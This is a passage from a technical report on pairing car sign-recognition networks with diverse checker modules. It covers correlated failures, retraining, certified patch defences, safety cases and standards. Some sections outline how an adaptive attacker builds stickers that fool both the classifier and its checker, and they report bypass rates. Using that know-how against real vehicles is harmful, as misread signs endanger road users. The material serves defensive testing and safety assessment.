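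Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

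Concentrating on hard signs can make testing more efficient, because a thousand snow-covered signs reveal more about how two modules fail together than a thousand clean ones. Even so, Gottschalk and colleagues don't discount harmless-looking frames when they estimate test size, because fatal accidents with automated driving have started in situations that people would have considered safe. Testers can use a sample of known hard conditions to estimate how often both modules fail in those conditions, but not to rule out joint failures in conditions that nobody thought of.

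It is much easier to show that a pair is bad. In the running example, 10,000 stop signs would produce about 60 coincident failures if the errors had a correlation of 0.6, and about one if they were independent. A team can therefore reject a poor checker in a few weeks and spend its budget for large tests on the remaining candidates.

### When one of the pair learns something new

Even the result of a test on 3 million signs applies only to the two modules tested. Car makers retrain their networks regularly, and a network that improves on average can still fail on inputs it used to handle.

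Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to tell normal internet traffic from attacks, first on 40% of their data and then on twice as much. Retraining raised its accuracy on 170,603 test items from 97.7% to 99%. But the retrained network misclassified 784 items that it had classified correctly before. These were less than 0.5% of the test set but nearly half of the network's remaining mistakes.

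The effect of such new mistakes on a pair depends on which inputs they occur on. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a camera network might have been compensating for a weakness in a lidar channel, and that retraining the network could remove this compensation without anyone noticing.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested a similar possibility in CARLA. They saved a neural driving program at five stages of training and paired each version, called C1 to C5, with the same safety monitor. The monitor contained no machine learning. It used lidar to track obstacles and braked if the car was about to hit one.

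Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The team first let each version drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived, then replayed the same drive with the monitor running and allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This kept the comparison fair, but it also meant the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them.

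The table compares the two safest versions. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| Traffic and version | Crashes without monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Default, C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles, C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles, C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when each drove alone, but 18% more often when each drove with the monitor. Training had mostly removed the kinds of crash that the monitor could prevent. If the team had assumed that the monitor would work as well with C5 as with C2, they would have underestimated C5's crash rate by an average of 39% across the four levels of traffic.

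The fall in the monitor's effectiveness is more convincing than the rise in crashes. Every drive ended at its first crash, so the 18% comes from at most about 150 crashes for C2 and 240 for C5. Chance could produce a difference of that size, although it is a less likely explanation because the monitored car did worse with C5 at all four levels of traffic. The result also comes from one training run of a program that crashed every few kilometres at its best, and Terrosi and colleagues claim only to have shown that the effect can occur. They conclude that a manufacturer has to retest the whole combination after every change to the learned part.

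One common way of choosing training data could make the effect stronger. Terrosi and colleagues ask what would happen if a developer trained the driving program using the monitor's alerts, and the running example suggests an answer for signs. At a correlation of 0.6, the main classifier misreads 10,000 of a million stop signs, and the checker reads 3,960 of those correctly. Suppose the car maker labels the disagreements and retrains the main classifier until it gets all 3,960 right. Its error rate falls from 1% to 0.6%, but the checker now catches none of its mistakes, because both modules still misread the other 6,040 signs.

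Combining the new error rate with the checker's old record of catching 40% of mistakes would give a wrong estimate of about 3,650 coincident failures. To avoid this, the car maker can set aside a random sample of signs that it never uses for training, label all of them whether or not the modules agreed, and run both modules on the sample after each update. It will have to replace the sample from time to time, because developers who see the results will gradually tune both modules to it.

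## Testing against an attacker who knows about the checker

Bosch's 2020 proposal assumed that an attack would target only the neural network. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of attacker static, because the attacker uses existing methods without considering any defence. But anyone can buy a car and try altered signs on it, so a checker built into thousands of cars won't stay secret for long.

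An adaptive attacker, who knows about the checker, needs one physical object that makes both the checker and the main classifier give the same wrong label. If they can calculate gradients for both, they can add the two losses and search for a pattern that raises the sum. If the checker uses fixed rules with no useful gradient, they can try small random changes and keep the ones that help.

### One object, two targets

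In the worked example with 101 features, reversing the textures left the shape checker's score at 0.5. An attacker who knows about the checker could also cover part of the outline, which lowers the shape feature from 1 to 0.4 and the checker's score to −0.1. This also makes the main classifier easier to fool, because it uses shape too. The attacker now has to lower each texture feature by only about 0.24 instead of 0.3. However, people can see the damaged outline.

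Ji and colleagues point out that drivers look mainly at a sign's numbers and arrows, which the team's edge patterns leave clear, so people may not pay much attention to the patterns. An outline checker measures that same edge, although the team didn't try to fool one. Even an obvious pattern can look harmless. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes patterns that people would take for advertising logos or graffiti, but that sign-recognition systems, including two commercial ones from leading car brands, mistake for signs.

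The attack gets harder when fooling one module interferes with fooling the other. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against patches on pedestrians. Adaptive attacks got past many of them, but a few still worked, including Jedi, which looks for unusually busy texture. Zheng and colleagues explain that smoothing a patch to avoid Jedi also makes the patch less effective.

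Results on stop signs support only half of this. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that smoothing the pattern did weaken the attack, reducing its success rate against an undefended detector from 72.8% of images to 37.5%. But adding Jedi raised the smooth pattern's success rate to 48.3%.

To fool some checkers, an attacker may have to alter a sign so that people misread it too. For example, to make a good digit reader output "80" for a 30 sign, the attacker might have to paint something that drivers would also read as an 8. If the digit reader is a neural network, as in the text-reading checkers described earlier, a much less visible change may be enough.

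### Detectors that failed in 2017

Warren He and colleagues tested three combinations of weak defences. Two had parts chosen to make up for each other's weaknesses, and the third joined three independent detectors. Adaptive attacks defeated all three with small changes to the images, and the combinations were hardly more resilient than their strongest parts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. Many of these methods failed to detect adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know a detector was in use.

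*ATHENA* (2020) reports more encouraging results for larger and more varied collections of weak defences, whose members can complement each other. It also finds that two or three weak defences rarely work against every kind of attacker, and a main classifier with one checker is a collection of only two.

The combinations in He's experiments all used the same image, and the attacker could change any pixel. The failures are therefore a strong reason to doubt a second image network as a checker, but a weaker reason to doubt a checker with its own sensor.

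### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Together, a main classifier and a checker that warns of disagreement form a detector, which gives either a label or a warning for each image. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that from a detector robust to every change up to size ε, one can build a classifier robust to every change up to ε/2.

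Suppose an attacker has changed a photograph of a stop sign by ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original photograph is within range and the detector accepts it. Every image in the search is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector either rejects it or labels it correctly, and the first accepted image gives the right label.

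This search would take far too long in practice. But Tramèr argues that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing time does, so a claim about a detector should be about as surprising as the matching claim about a classifier. He made this comparison for 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One detector's claimed accuracy under attack was 75%, while the best classifier reached 30% against changes half as large. This doesn't prove the claims false, but most of the teams had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

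The proof works only with a measure of distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Sticker size usually fails this condition. On a 32-by-32-pixel image, an attacker could put a 5-by-5 sticker in one corner and then another in the opposite corner. Each sticker covers 25 pixels, but a single square sticker covering both areas would have to fill all 1,024. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar proof exists for stickers.

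The proof also applies to a checker that measures distance with lidar, because the input can include the lidar points as well as the image. The result is less surprising in that case. If stickers can't alter the lidar points, a classifier could use those points to decide whether a solid object is present, and its resistance to stickers would not be a breakthrough. But only the image shows whether a sign reads "stop" or "45", so a claim to detect every small change that makes the car confuse the two still implies a very robust image classifier.

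### Adaptive tests on driving systems

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026), from the chip maker Qualcomm, tests a checker for street scenes. The main system draws boxes around objects, and the checker, a second neural network, traces their outlines. A box and an outline match if they overlap enough and have the same label. A score from 0 to 1 measures how many match across the whole image, and a low score triggers a warning.

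The table gives accuracy as mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, on a scale of 0 to 100. All these attacks changed the whole image digitally.

| Attack | Main system's accuracy | Checker's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the main system | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the checker | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
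| On both, while making them agree | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The last attack ruined both networks' results and raised their agreement to 0.52. A random attacked image still had lower agreement than a random clean one about 95% of the time. But if the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of clean images would catch only half the attacks.

A score for the whole image is also a poor way to detect an attack on one sign. If both networks find the same 20 objects and disagree only about the label on a stop sign, the score is 0.95, which is above the average for clean images. A sign checker should compare the two networks' labels for each sign separately.

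Chen and colleagues recommend pairs of networks with similar designs, which were best at detecting attacks aimed at one of the two. The attacks transferred between similar networks but caused different mistakes in each. Judging by the accuracy figures, however, the team ran the adaptive attack on a pair with different feature extractors. It might be easier to make two similar networks agree on a wrong answer.

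AdROD, the defence built by Wu and colleagues, generates up to ten new variants of its detector for each frame, so an attacker can't know exactly which ones are running. A pattern made for the ordinary detector hid the stop sign or spoiled its detection in 19.5% of images. The team then gave the attacker progressively more information, up to everything except the random numbers that produce the variants, and the success rate rose to at most 25.7%. When the attacker also tried to make the variants agree, the success rate fell because the two goals conflicted.

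Some of this resistance may be due to the attacks being weak. Patterns designed against ten variants at once worked on the ordinary detector in only 22% to 33% of images, while the simple pattern worked in 73%. An attack that often fails against an undefended detector is a poor test of a defence. Tramèr also warns that defences based on randomness are notoriously hard to evaluate.

Both teams also tested printed signs outdoors, but not with adaptive patterns. Qualcomm designed its printed stop sign to fool only the main system. At 25 and 20 metres, the main system failed to recognise the sign but the checker still found it, as expected from Bosch's premise. Wu's outdoor tests used the standard pattern.

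*AD²* (2026), which detects interference with a car's camera signals, assumes the attacker doesn't know about the detector. It argues that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns. Even if that is true, sticker tests should still include adaptive attackers. Tests of motion and shape checks should include them too, because *FlyTrap* (2025) describes a physical attack on camera tracking systems that also targets such checks.

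### What a fair test report contains

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, says each defence needs tests against adaptive attackers and on harmless tasks. For a sign checker, the test report should first state whether the attacker knew the internals of both modules and the adjudicator's rule and thresholds, and how many attempts they had. It should also include simple attacks, because these sometimes work better than a complicated adaptive one.

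The report should also state the physical limits on the attack, such as the size, number and position of the stickers, and the distances, angles and lighting in which the stickers had to work. The testers should show the altered signs to people and record whether they still read them correctly and whether anything looks wrong to them. Without these limits, an attacker could cover the sign with a picture of another one.

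Testers should report each attack's success rate against the main classifier, the checker and the pair, using the same signs. An attack succeeds against the pair if the car acts on the wrong label without a warning. Testers should measure this over each whole approach to a sign as well as in single frames. They should also check that the attacks work on each module alone, since a badly designed attack could also have a low success rate against the pair.

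Finally, the report has to give the false alarm rate at the same threshold as the attack results. One detector in Tramèr's survey missed at most 5% of attacks on handwritten digits but also rejected up to 20% of ordinary digits. At that rate, a fleet that passes a million stop signs would get up to 200,000 false alarms. To compare detectors fairly, Tramèr adds the rates of missed attacks, false alarms and ordinary classification errors, which gives an upper limit on the total error rate.

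### A guarantee from covering parts of the sign

Someone may find a better attack than any a team has tried, but a certified defence proves that no attack of a certain kind can succeed on a given image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies one such defence, PatchCleanser, to German traffic signs. PatchCleanser needs no second algorithm because it compares one classifier's predictions for the same image with different parts covered.

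For an image 32 pixels wide and a sticker of 5 by 5 pixels, the defence uses 36 square masks, each 9 pixels wide. They overlap so that at least one mask completely covers the sticker wherever it is. The team tests a clean photograph under each mask and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all, and certifies the photograph if the classifier gives the right label every time.

Suppose an attacker adds a sticker to that sign. The system reads the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. At least one mask hides the sticker, so at least one reading is correct. If all 36 agree, they are all correct.

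If some readings differ from the majority, the system adds every possible second mask to each image that produced one. It accepts a minority label only if the label stays the same under all the second masks. A wrong label fails this test because one of the second masks hides the sticker, which changes the label to the right one. A reading made with the sticker already hidden passes because it stays correct under every second mask. If no minority reading passes, the readings with the sticker hidden must be in the majority, so the system uses the majority's label.

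Traffic signs are difficult because the part that distinguishes one from another is often small and near the centre. Speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits. A small network with normal training misread about 3% of signs when the mask was near the border and 50% to 59% when it was over the centre. The defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit photographs in the test.

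Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the networks on signs covered with pairs of the same masks, and placed extra masks near the centre.

| Network and training | Ordinary signs, no defence | Ordinary signs, with defence | Certified | Signs with stickers, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small network, masked | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
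| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The last column comes from attacks on the undefended network, so an attacker who adapts to the defense could do better. For ResNet-50 with masked training, no sticker within the limit can reduce accuracy on these photographs below 60.0%. The improvement is large, but the team doesn't report how many speed-limit signs it applies to.

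The certified system misreads 6.3% of ordinary signs, compared with 0.8% for an undefended ResNet-50 with normal training. It may also have to classify each image up to 666 times.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers one square sticker that takes up 2.4% of the image. If a sign 75 centimetres wide fills the image, the sticker would be about 12 centimetres wide. The guarantee doesn't cover fog, mud, a band around the edge, the several stickers on Eykholt's stop sign, or the two bars that MohajerAnsari and colleagues attached to a speed-limit sign, which covered about 19% of the sign. It also applies only once the car has found and cropped the sign, so it doesn't protect against attacks that hide a sign or make the car detect one that isn't there.

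A car on the road can't check whether the sign ahead is one of the 60%, because certification requires a clean photograph and the correct label. The team used 2,000 of the 12,630 test photographs, trained each network once and added all the stickers digitally. The proof holds for the photographs it certifies, but the share of certifiable signs on real roads could be quite different.

Unlike the masking proof, a different checker has no fixed limit on the size or shape of an attack. It might catch a large sticker, an edge band or a projected sign, but without a guarantee. A designer could use masking against small stickers and a checker against attacks the proof excludes, such as hidden and phantom signs. The checker would still need adaptive tests with printed or projected signs.

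## Arguing that the car is safe because the checker is different

Test results for a checker don't show by themselves that a car is safe to drive. For that, a manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. With the numbers from the running example, a tempting argument for a car with a checker goes like this:

1. The main classifier misreads at most 1 in 100 stop signs.
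2. The checker misreads at most 1 in 100 stop signs.
3. They use different algorithms.
4. They therefore fail independently.
5. They therefore both misread the same sign at most once in 10,000 stop signs.
6. Whenever only one misreads a sign, they disagree and the car responds safely.
7. The car therefore drives through at most 1 in 10,000 stop signs by mistake.

The arithmetic is right, and ordinary testing can support the two error rates. But the argument fails because different algorithms don't necessarily fail independently. Snow on a sign can make both modules misread it, however different their code is. At the correlation of 0.6 used earlier, both would misread about 60 signs in 10,000 instead of one.

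The manufacturer can repair this argument by running both modules on the same labelled signs and counting the mistakes they share. This measures the rate of coincident failure directly, so the manufacturer no longer needs to claim independence. The count is the evidence, though the difference between the algorithms is a good reason to expect it to be low.

The claim that the car responds safely to every disagreement needs separate evidence, because the adjudicator may react too late or brake on a motorway. Both error rates are for ordinary signs, so the conclusion doesn't cover signs that someone has altered.

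People keep using the argument because the alternative, direct statistical proof that the car's perception is better than a human's, is expensive. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that such proof would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost more than a trillion euros.

### Mobileye's two cars in one

The best-known public version of the argument comes from Mobileye, which makes the warning camera that treated projected signs as real in the Ben-Gurion tests. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two fleets of development cars, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. The finished car will contain both systems, with the cameras as the main one. Each system builds its own model of the surroundings, whereas many competitors merge all their sensor data into a single model.

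Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. SlashGear's *Watch the video Mobileye says casts doubt on every other autonomous car project* quotes his answer, that it is in all likelihood the product of the two probabilities. Mobileye applies the same multiplication to missed objects in its account of its safety methodology. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* says each system therefore needs only tens of thousands of hours of test data, instead of the hundreds of millions needed for a car that merges its sensors.

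Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, worked through the numbers for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. He wants a dangerous perception failure no more than once in 10 million hours of driving. If the camera system and the radar-lidar system each fail once in 10,000 hours, he multiplies the two figures and gets once in 100 million hours, ten times better than the target. A hundred cars could demonstrate each system's rate in a few months. (He calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but from his own figure of one injury accident per 50,000 hours it should be 2,000 times.)

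With failures this rare, a correlation of only 0.001 between them is enough to eliminate the tenfold margin, bringing the combined figure down to about 9 million hours, just short of the target. A correlation of 0.6, as in Gottschalk's small image networks, would bring it down to about 17,000 hours, hardly better than one system alone. A camera and a lidar should have a far lower correlation than that, but somebody has to show that it is below 0.001.

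Multiplying hours also relies on an unstated assumption about how long failures last. Two independent systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours will be down together once in 100 million hours only if each failure lasts about half an hour. If failures last a second, they coincide far less often. If they last two days, as when mud stays on a sensor, they coincide about once in a million hours.

Mobileye's paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) anticipates the objection about independence by assuming only that two systems fail together at most *c* times as often as independent ones would, where *c* is some modest number. It accepts that bad weather affects both cameras and lidar but argues that a camera tends to miss objects in snow, while a lidar tends to report objects that aren't there, so their mistakes don't coincide if engineers count misses and false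 detections separately.

This is a fair point, and it would help a designer of sign checkers too. But thick fog can blind both systems and make them miss the same lorry. *c* can also be large. In Weast's example, a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a *c* of about 6,000.

In an article listed by the news aggregator MacSurfer, Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, responded to Mobileye. He praised the company for stating its assumptions openly but found it "hard to believe" that failures would be as independent as it assumed, and said that someone would have to demonstrate it. Koopman was talking about lidar and radar, which are now part of the same Mobileye system. His demand applies equally to the assumption that camera failures are independent of radar and lidar failures.

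Causes other than weather could also make both systems fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays data before the car combines it, and calibration errors that shift positions while every sensor still appears to be working normally. Separate processing should keep some of these faults to one system, if the clocks, power supplies and calibration routines are separate too. Mobileye also filters both systems' models of the surroundings through one set of safety rules, so a mistake in those rules would affect both.

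The argument is very weak for road signs. The radar-lidar system can't read a sign's face, so it would have to rely on something like Mobileye's crowdsourced maps, which may repeat a camera network's mistakes. Mobileye's multiplication covers only missed objects, so it isn't evidence that a car will notice a misread sign.

### What diversity has delivered

Diversity is still useful. Bloomfield and colleagues report an average gain of 10 to 100 times in their TIGARS notes, based on the Knight and Leveson experiment and a programming competition with many thousands of entrants. That is a large gain for the effort of writing a second program.

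However, a safety case concerns one particular pair of modules, and the average may not describe that pair. If each module misreads 1 in 100 signs, the gain would be a hundredfold if their errors were independent, but only 1.7-fold if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. The old experiments also used programs with exact specifications, and nobody has an exact specification of what a stop sign looks like in every kind of weather.

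Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers use diversity to reduce their trust in any single learned component, but without assuming independence. Where possible, developers should estimate the correlation from experimental data. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest varying the development tools, network designs and training data, keeping the testing team separate from the development team, using different networks for different operating conditions, and checking for new mistakes after retraining. The people responsible for a vehicle should weigh the benefits of diversity against the extra complexity and the larger attack surface (the number of places an attacker can reach). Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov repeat this advice in *Mitigating potential deviations*, guidance for the car industry published by the University of York.

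One of their suggestions is to put sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels. This should help against hardware faults, but it helps less with a sign checker, because two suppliers may have trained their models on the same pictures.

The team's own test vehicle, a converted golf cart, shows why a safety case needs more than simulation. The cart's safety monitor used lidar to find obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In a laboratory test, the lidar failed to detect an obstacle there or misjudged its distance, and the team had to move the obstacle before the monitor responded properly. This problem had not appeared in simulation, so a safety case based only on the simulator would have relied on a protection the cart didn't have.

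### A checker simple enough to be perfect

In one situation, engineers can multiply two probabilities without first showing that two modules fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked it out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, after Littlewood had helped to assess the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Two systems there can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many to plausibly be free of faults. The other is hard-wired and simple enough that it might be free of them.

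Suppose that the complex module fails on a share *p*A of demands, and that *p*B is the probability that the simple module contains any fault that could ever make it fail. If the simple module is perfect, it rescues every demand and the pair never fails. If it isn't, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time the complex module does. The pair can therefore fail only if the complex module fails and the simple one is imperfect:

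P(pair fails) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

With 0.01 and 0.1, the bound is 0.001.

The multiplication works because *p*B is the probability that the simple module contains a fault, not the rate at which it fails. Whether it contains a fault is fixed before the car meets any sign. If the complex module fails on a snowy sign, that shows the sign is hard, but it doesn't make a fault in the simple module more likely. The shared difficulty that makes multiplying two failure rates invalid therefore has no effect here.

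The result of 0.001, or 1,000 misses per million signs, is an average over two possibilities and not a forecast for the fleet. Every car in the fleet runs the same simple module, which is either perfect or not. Over a million stop signs, there is a 90% chance that the pair misses none and a 10% chance that it misses up to 10,000.

Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for causes that make both modules fail, such as a misunderstood requirement, which makes the bound approximately *C* + *p*A × *p*B. In their example, *C* is 1 in 100,000, *p*A is 1 in 1,000 and *p*B is 1 in 100. The bound is then about 2 in 100,000, half of it from common causes. For a sign checker that shares the main classifier's camera, *C* would have to include failures caused by the camera.

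Nobody knows *p*A and *p*B exactly either, and an assessor's doubts about the two can be connected. An assessor who sees the complex module fail in a test may start to wonder whether the developers of both modules understood the task. One remedy is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that *p*A is below 0.01 and 90% sure that *p*B is below 0.1 can be 85% sure that the pair's failure rate is below 0.001. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended this work to modules that are very nearly perfect.

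A sign checker can't be proved perfect in this sense. A programmer might prove that a short routine always outputs "stop" when the red area in an image has eight corners, but no proof can show that every real stop sign will produce such an area. Littlewood and Rushby make the same point about aircraft monitors. The condition a monitor checks is a model of the outside world, and the model fits some situations better than others, so engineers have to measure how reliable it is.

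In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll that fast as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that an electronic data link had failed. The monitor worked as its designers had specified, and the automatic reset that followed blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

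For a sign checker, the bound therefore needs another term:

P(pair fails) ≤ *p*A × *p*B + P(main classifier fails and the sign doesn't fit the checker's rule)

If the rule doesn't fit 60% of the signs that the main classifier misreads, the new term is 0.006 and the total rises from 0.001 to 0.007. No proof can reduce the new term, which makes up most of the total, so the designer again has to test both modules on the same signs. An attacker can raise the total further by using signs that don't fit the rule, such as signs with a corner taped over.

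A single failure in final testing is also enough to refute a claim of perfection, according to Littlewood and Rushby, who would then replace the whole module. A shape checker would probably fail early in testing unless its specification excluded faded, distant and partly hidden signs. No one could plausibly claim perfection for a checker with a neural text reader.

The result might be more useful if the simple module didn't have to judge pictures. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check conditions taken directly from the safety case. For a car, one such condition is that it must stop before crossing the line at a mapped stop junction. A short program could check this from the car's position, its speed and the map, and stickers would not affect it. Its designer would still have to measure how often the map or the position is wrong.

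Such a monitor must also rarely brake without cause, because unneeded braking is a danger the car didn't have before. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that where a false alarm has serious consequences, the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause one may have to be as low as one in a million. If tests show that even a faulty monitor would seldom raise a false alarm, they think one in a thousand could be enough.

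### Three alarms on one network

Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay, who work at NVIDIA, Qualcomm and Saab, propose a different kind of diversity in *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications* (2024). They want to address overconfident networks, which give a firm answer to an input unlike anything in their training data. They attach several detectors to the main network instead of adding a second reading of the sign. Each detector checks whether the input is unusual, and the results are combined by vote.

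The paper reviews nine techniques and identifies three as clearly suitable for the vote. The first is a reject class, an extra label meaning "none of these" that the network learns in training. The second, an isolation forest, uses random decision trees to find inputs that are easy to separate from the rest. The third, the local outlier factor, measures whether an input lies in a sparser region than its neighbours.

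The voting rule can raise an alarm when any one of the three detectors does, or only when at least two do. As an example with invented figures, suppose each detector misses 20% of unusual inputs, raises a false alarm on 2% of ordinary ones, and makes errors independently of the others.

| Rule | Unusual inputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 20% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 5.9% |
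| At least two of three | 10.4% | 0.12% |

Pitale and colleagues recommend the more sensitive rule where a missed input would be dangerous, and the majority rule where false alarms do more harm. Their example of majority voting uses the sensitive rule instead, because one strong objection outweighs two approvals. If the three detectors always made the same errors, both rules would miss 20% and raise false alarms on 2%, the same as one detector.

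It is again doubtful that the detectors are independent. Pitale and colleagues suggest that they may be diverse because they use different mathematical expressions. But logistic regression and the support vector machine in the 2016 digit tests also used different mathematics, and more than 90% of the attacks made for one worked on the other. The detectors here have even more in common, because the reject class is an output of the main network and, in the proposed design, the other two techniques use signals from inside it. If stickers make those signals look like the ones from an ordinary speed-limit sign, all three detectors get the same misleading data.

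Pitale and colleagues ran no experiments and leave both the tests and a detailed study of diversity to future work, so a safety case can't rely on their proposal as evidence that the detectors fail on different inputs. Designers can still use their list of techniques whose outputs are easy for a voter to compare.

### Standards and law

Four international documents divide up the work of showing that a car's electronics and software are safe.

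| Document | What it covers | Example for a sign checker |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards caused by faults in electronics and software | A crashed program or a failed memory chip |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards caused by performance limits without any fault, and by foreseeable misuse | Both modules misread a snow-covered sign |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Safety of AI components, including their data and training | The training pictures contain no faded signs |
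| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life | Someone designs stickers to fool both modules |

ISO 26262 comes closest to the idea behind a checker. It grades safety requirements from A, the least strict, to D. A developer may split a D requirement between two elements and develop each to a lower grade, such as B for both, if the two are sufficiently independent. Each element must be able to meet the original requirement alone. The developer must also analyse dependent failures by looking for single causes that defeat both elements and for failures that spread from one to the other.

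Splitting a requirement this way lets the developer build each part to a less strict standard, but it doesn't justify multiplying the two parts' error rates. A checker that only raises an alarm also can't meet the requirement "stop at stop signs" by itself, although one connected to a suitable braking response might. Under the ISO 26262 definition that Pitale and colleagues quote, detection alone isn't enough, because a safety mechanism has to keep the function working or bring the car to a safe state.

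A neural network that misreads a snowy sign usually has no fault as ISO 26262 defines it, because the software is running as its developers built it. Such errors fall under ISO 21448, which requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger them, test the known conditions and search for others. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance specific to AI, but as a "publicly available specification" it has a lower status than a full international standard. Under ISO/SAE 21434, developers assess how feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do, which suits adversarial stickers better than a failure rate does. A thorough safety case for a checker has to draw on all four documents.

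Article 15 of the EU's AI Act provides that the robustness of high-risk AI systems "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which can include backup or fail-safe plans. This allows redundancy as a method but doesn't make it sufficient proof of robustness. The article also lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers may have to guard against.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to ordinary cars, however. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, only a few other articles apply to vehicles covered by EU type-approval law. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

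Many countries base those rules on UN regulations. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks, and Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, mainly on motorways, where stop signs are rare. The UN forum for vehicle rules planned to vote in June 2026 on a much broader regulation for automated driving that would require manufacturers to present a safety case. A manufacturer has to work from the final text and check its legal status in each country where it sells the car.

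### A small safety case for the stop-sign checker

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a shape-based checker in towns, in daylight and at up to 50 km/h. It claims that the main classifier and the checker both misread fewer than 1 in 1,000 untampered stop signs without a warning. The evidence below is invented.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two modules rarely misread the same ordinary sign | 3 shared mistakes on 10,000 randomly chosen stop signs, all labelled by people | A software update, a snowy winter missing from the sample, or many pictures of the same few signs |
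| The car responds safely when they disagree | Track tests, and simulations with other cars following | Signs that become readable too late, or a false stop on a fast road |
| Shared parts don't fail unnoticed | Deliberate faults in the camera, cropping, timing and calibration | A shared part that nobody tested |
| Stickers up to a stated size don't fool both | Attacks on both modules, printed and tested over whole approaches | A better attack, or an attacker who ignores the size limit |

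Three shared mistakes in 10,000 signs give a best estimate of 3 in 10,000. Allowing for chance, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 7.8 in 10,000, which supports the claim. Five shared mistakes would have raised that limit to about 10.5 in 10,000, too high to support the claim.

The first line of the table doesn't use the difference between the algorithms as evidence. If an assessor discovered that the shape checker contained a copy of part of the main classifier, the count of shared mistakes on ordinary signs would still be valid. The discovery would matter much more for the sticker claim. Nobody can sample future attacks at random, so that claim relies partly on the algorithms being different and partly on the attacks that the testers tried.

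The safety case doesn't cover fog, darkness or higher speeds, so the car must detect when it has left the permitted conditions. Attacks beyond the tested limits also remain a risk, and the manufacturer can't assign them a probability.

Even within the permitted conditions, the proven rate is modest. A car that passes 50 stop signs a day and silently misreads 1 in 1,000 would make that mistake about every 20 days. That may be acceptable if the car only displays the sign on the dashboard for an attentive driver. For a driverless car, the manufacturer would need a far larger test, or separate evidence that something else, such as a map or an obstacle monitor, prevents most of those mistakes from causing a crash.
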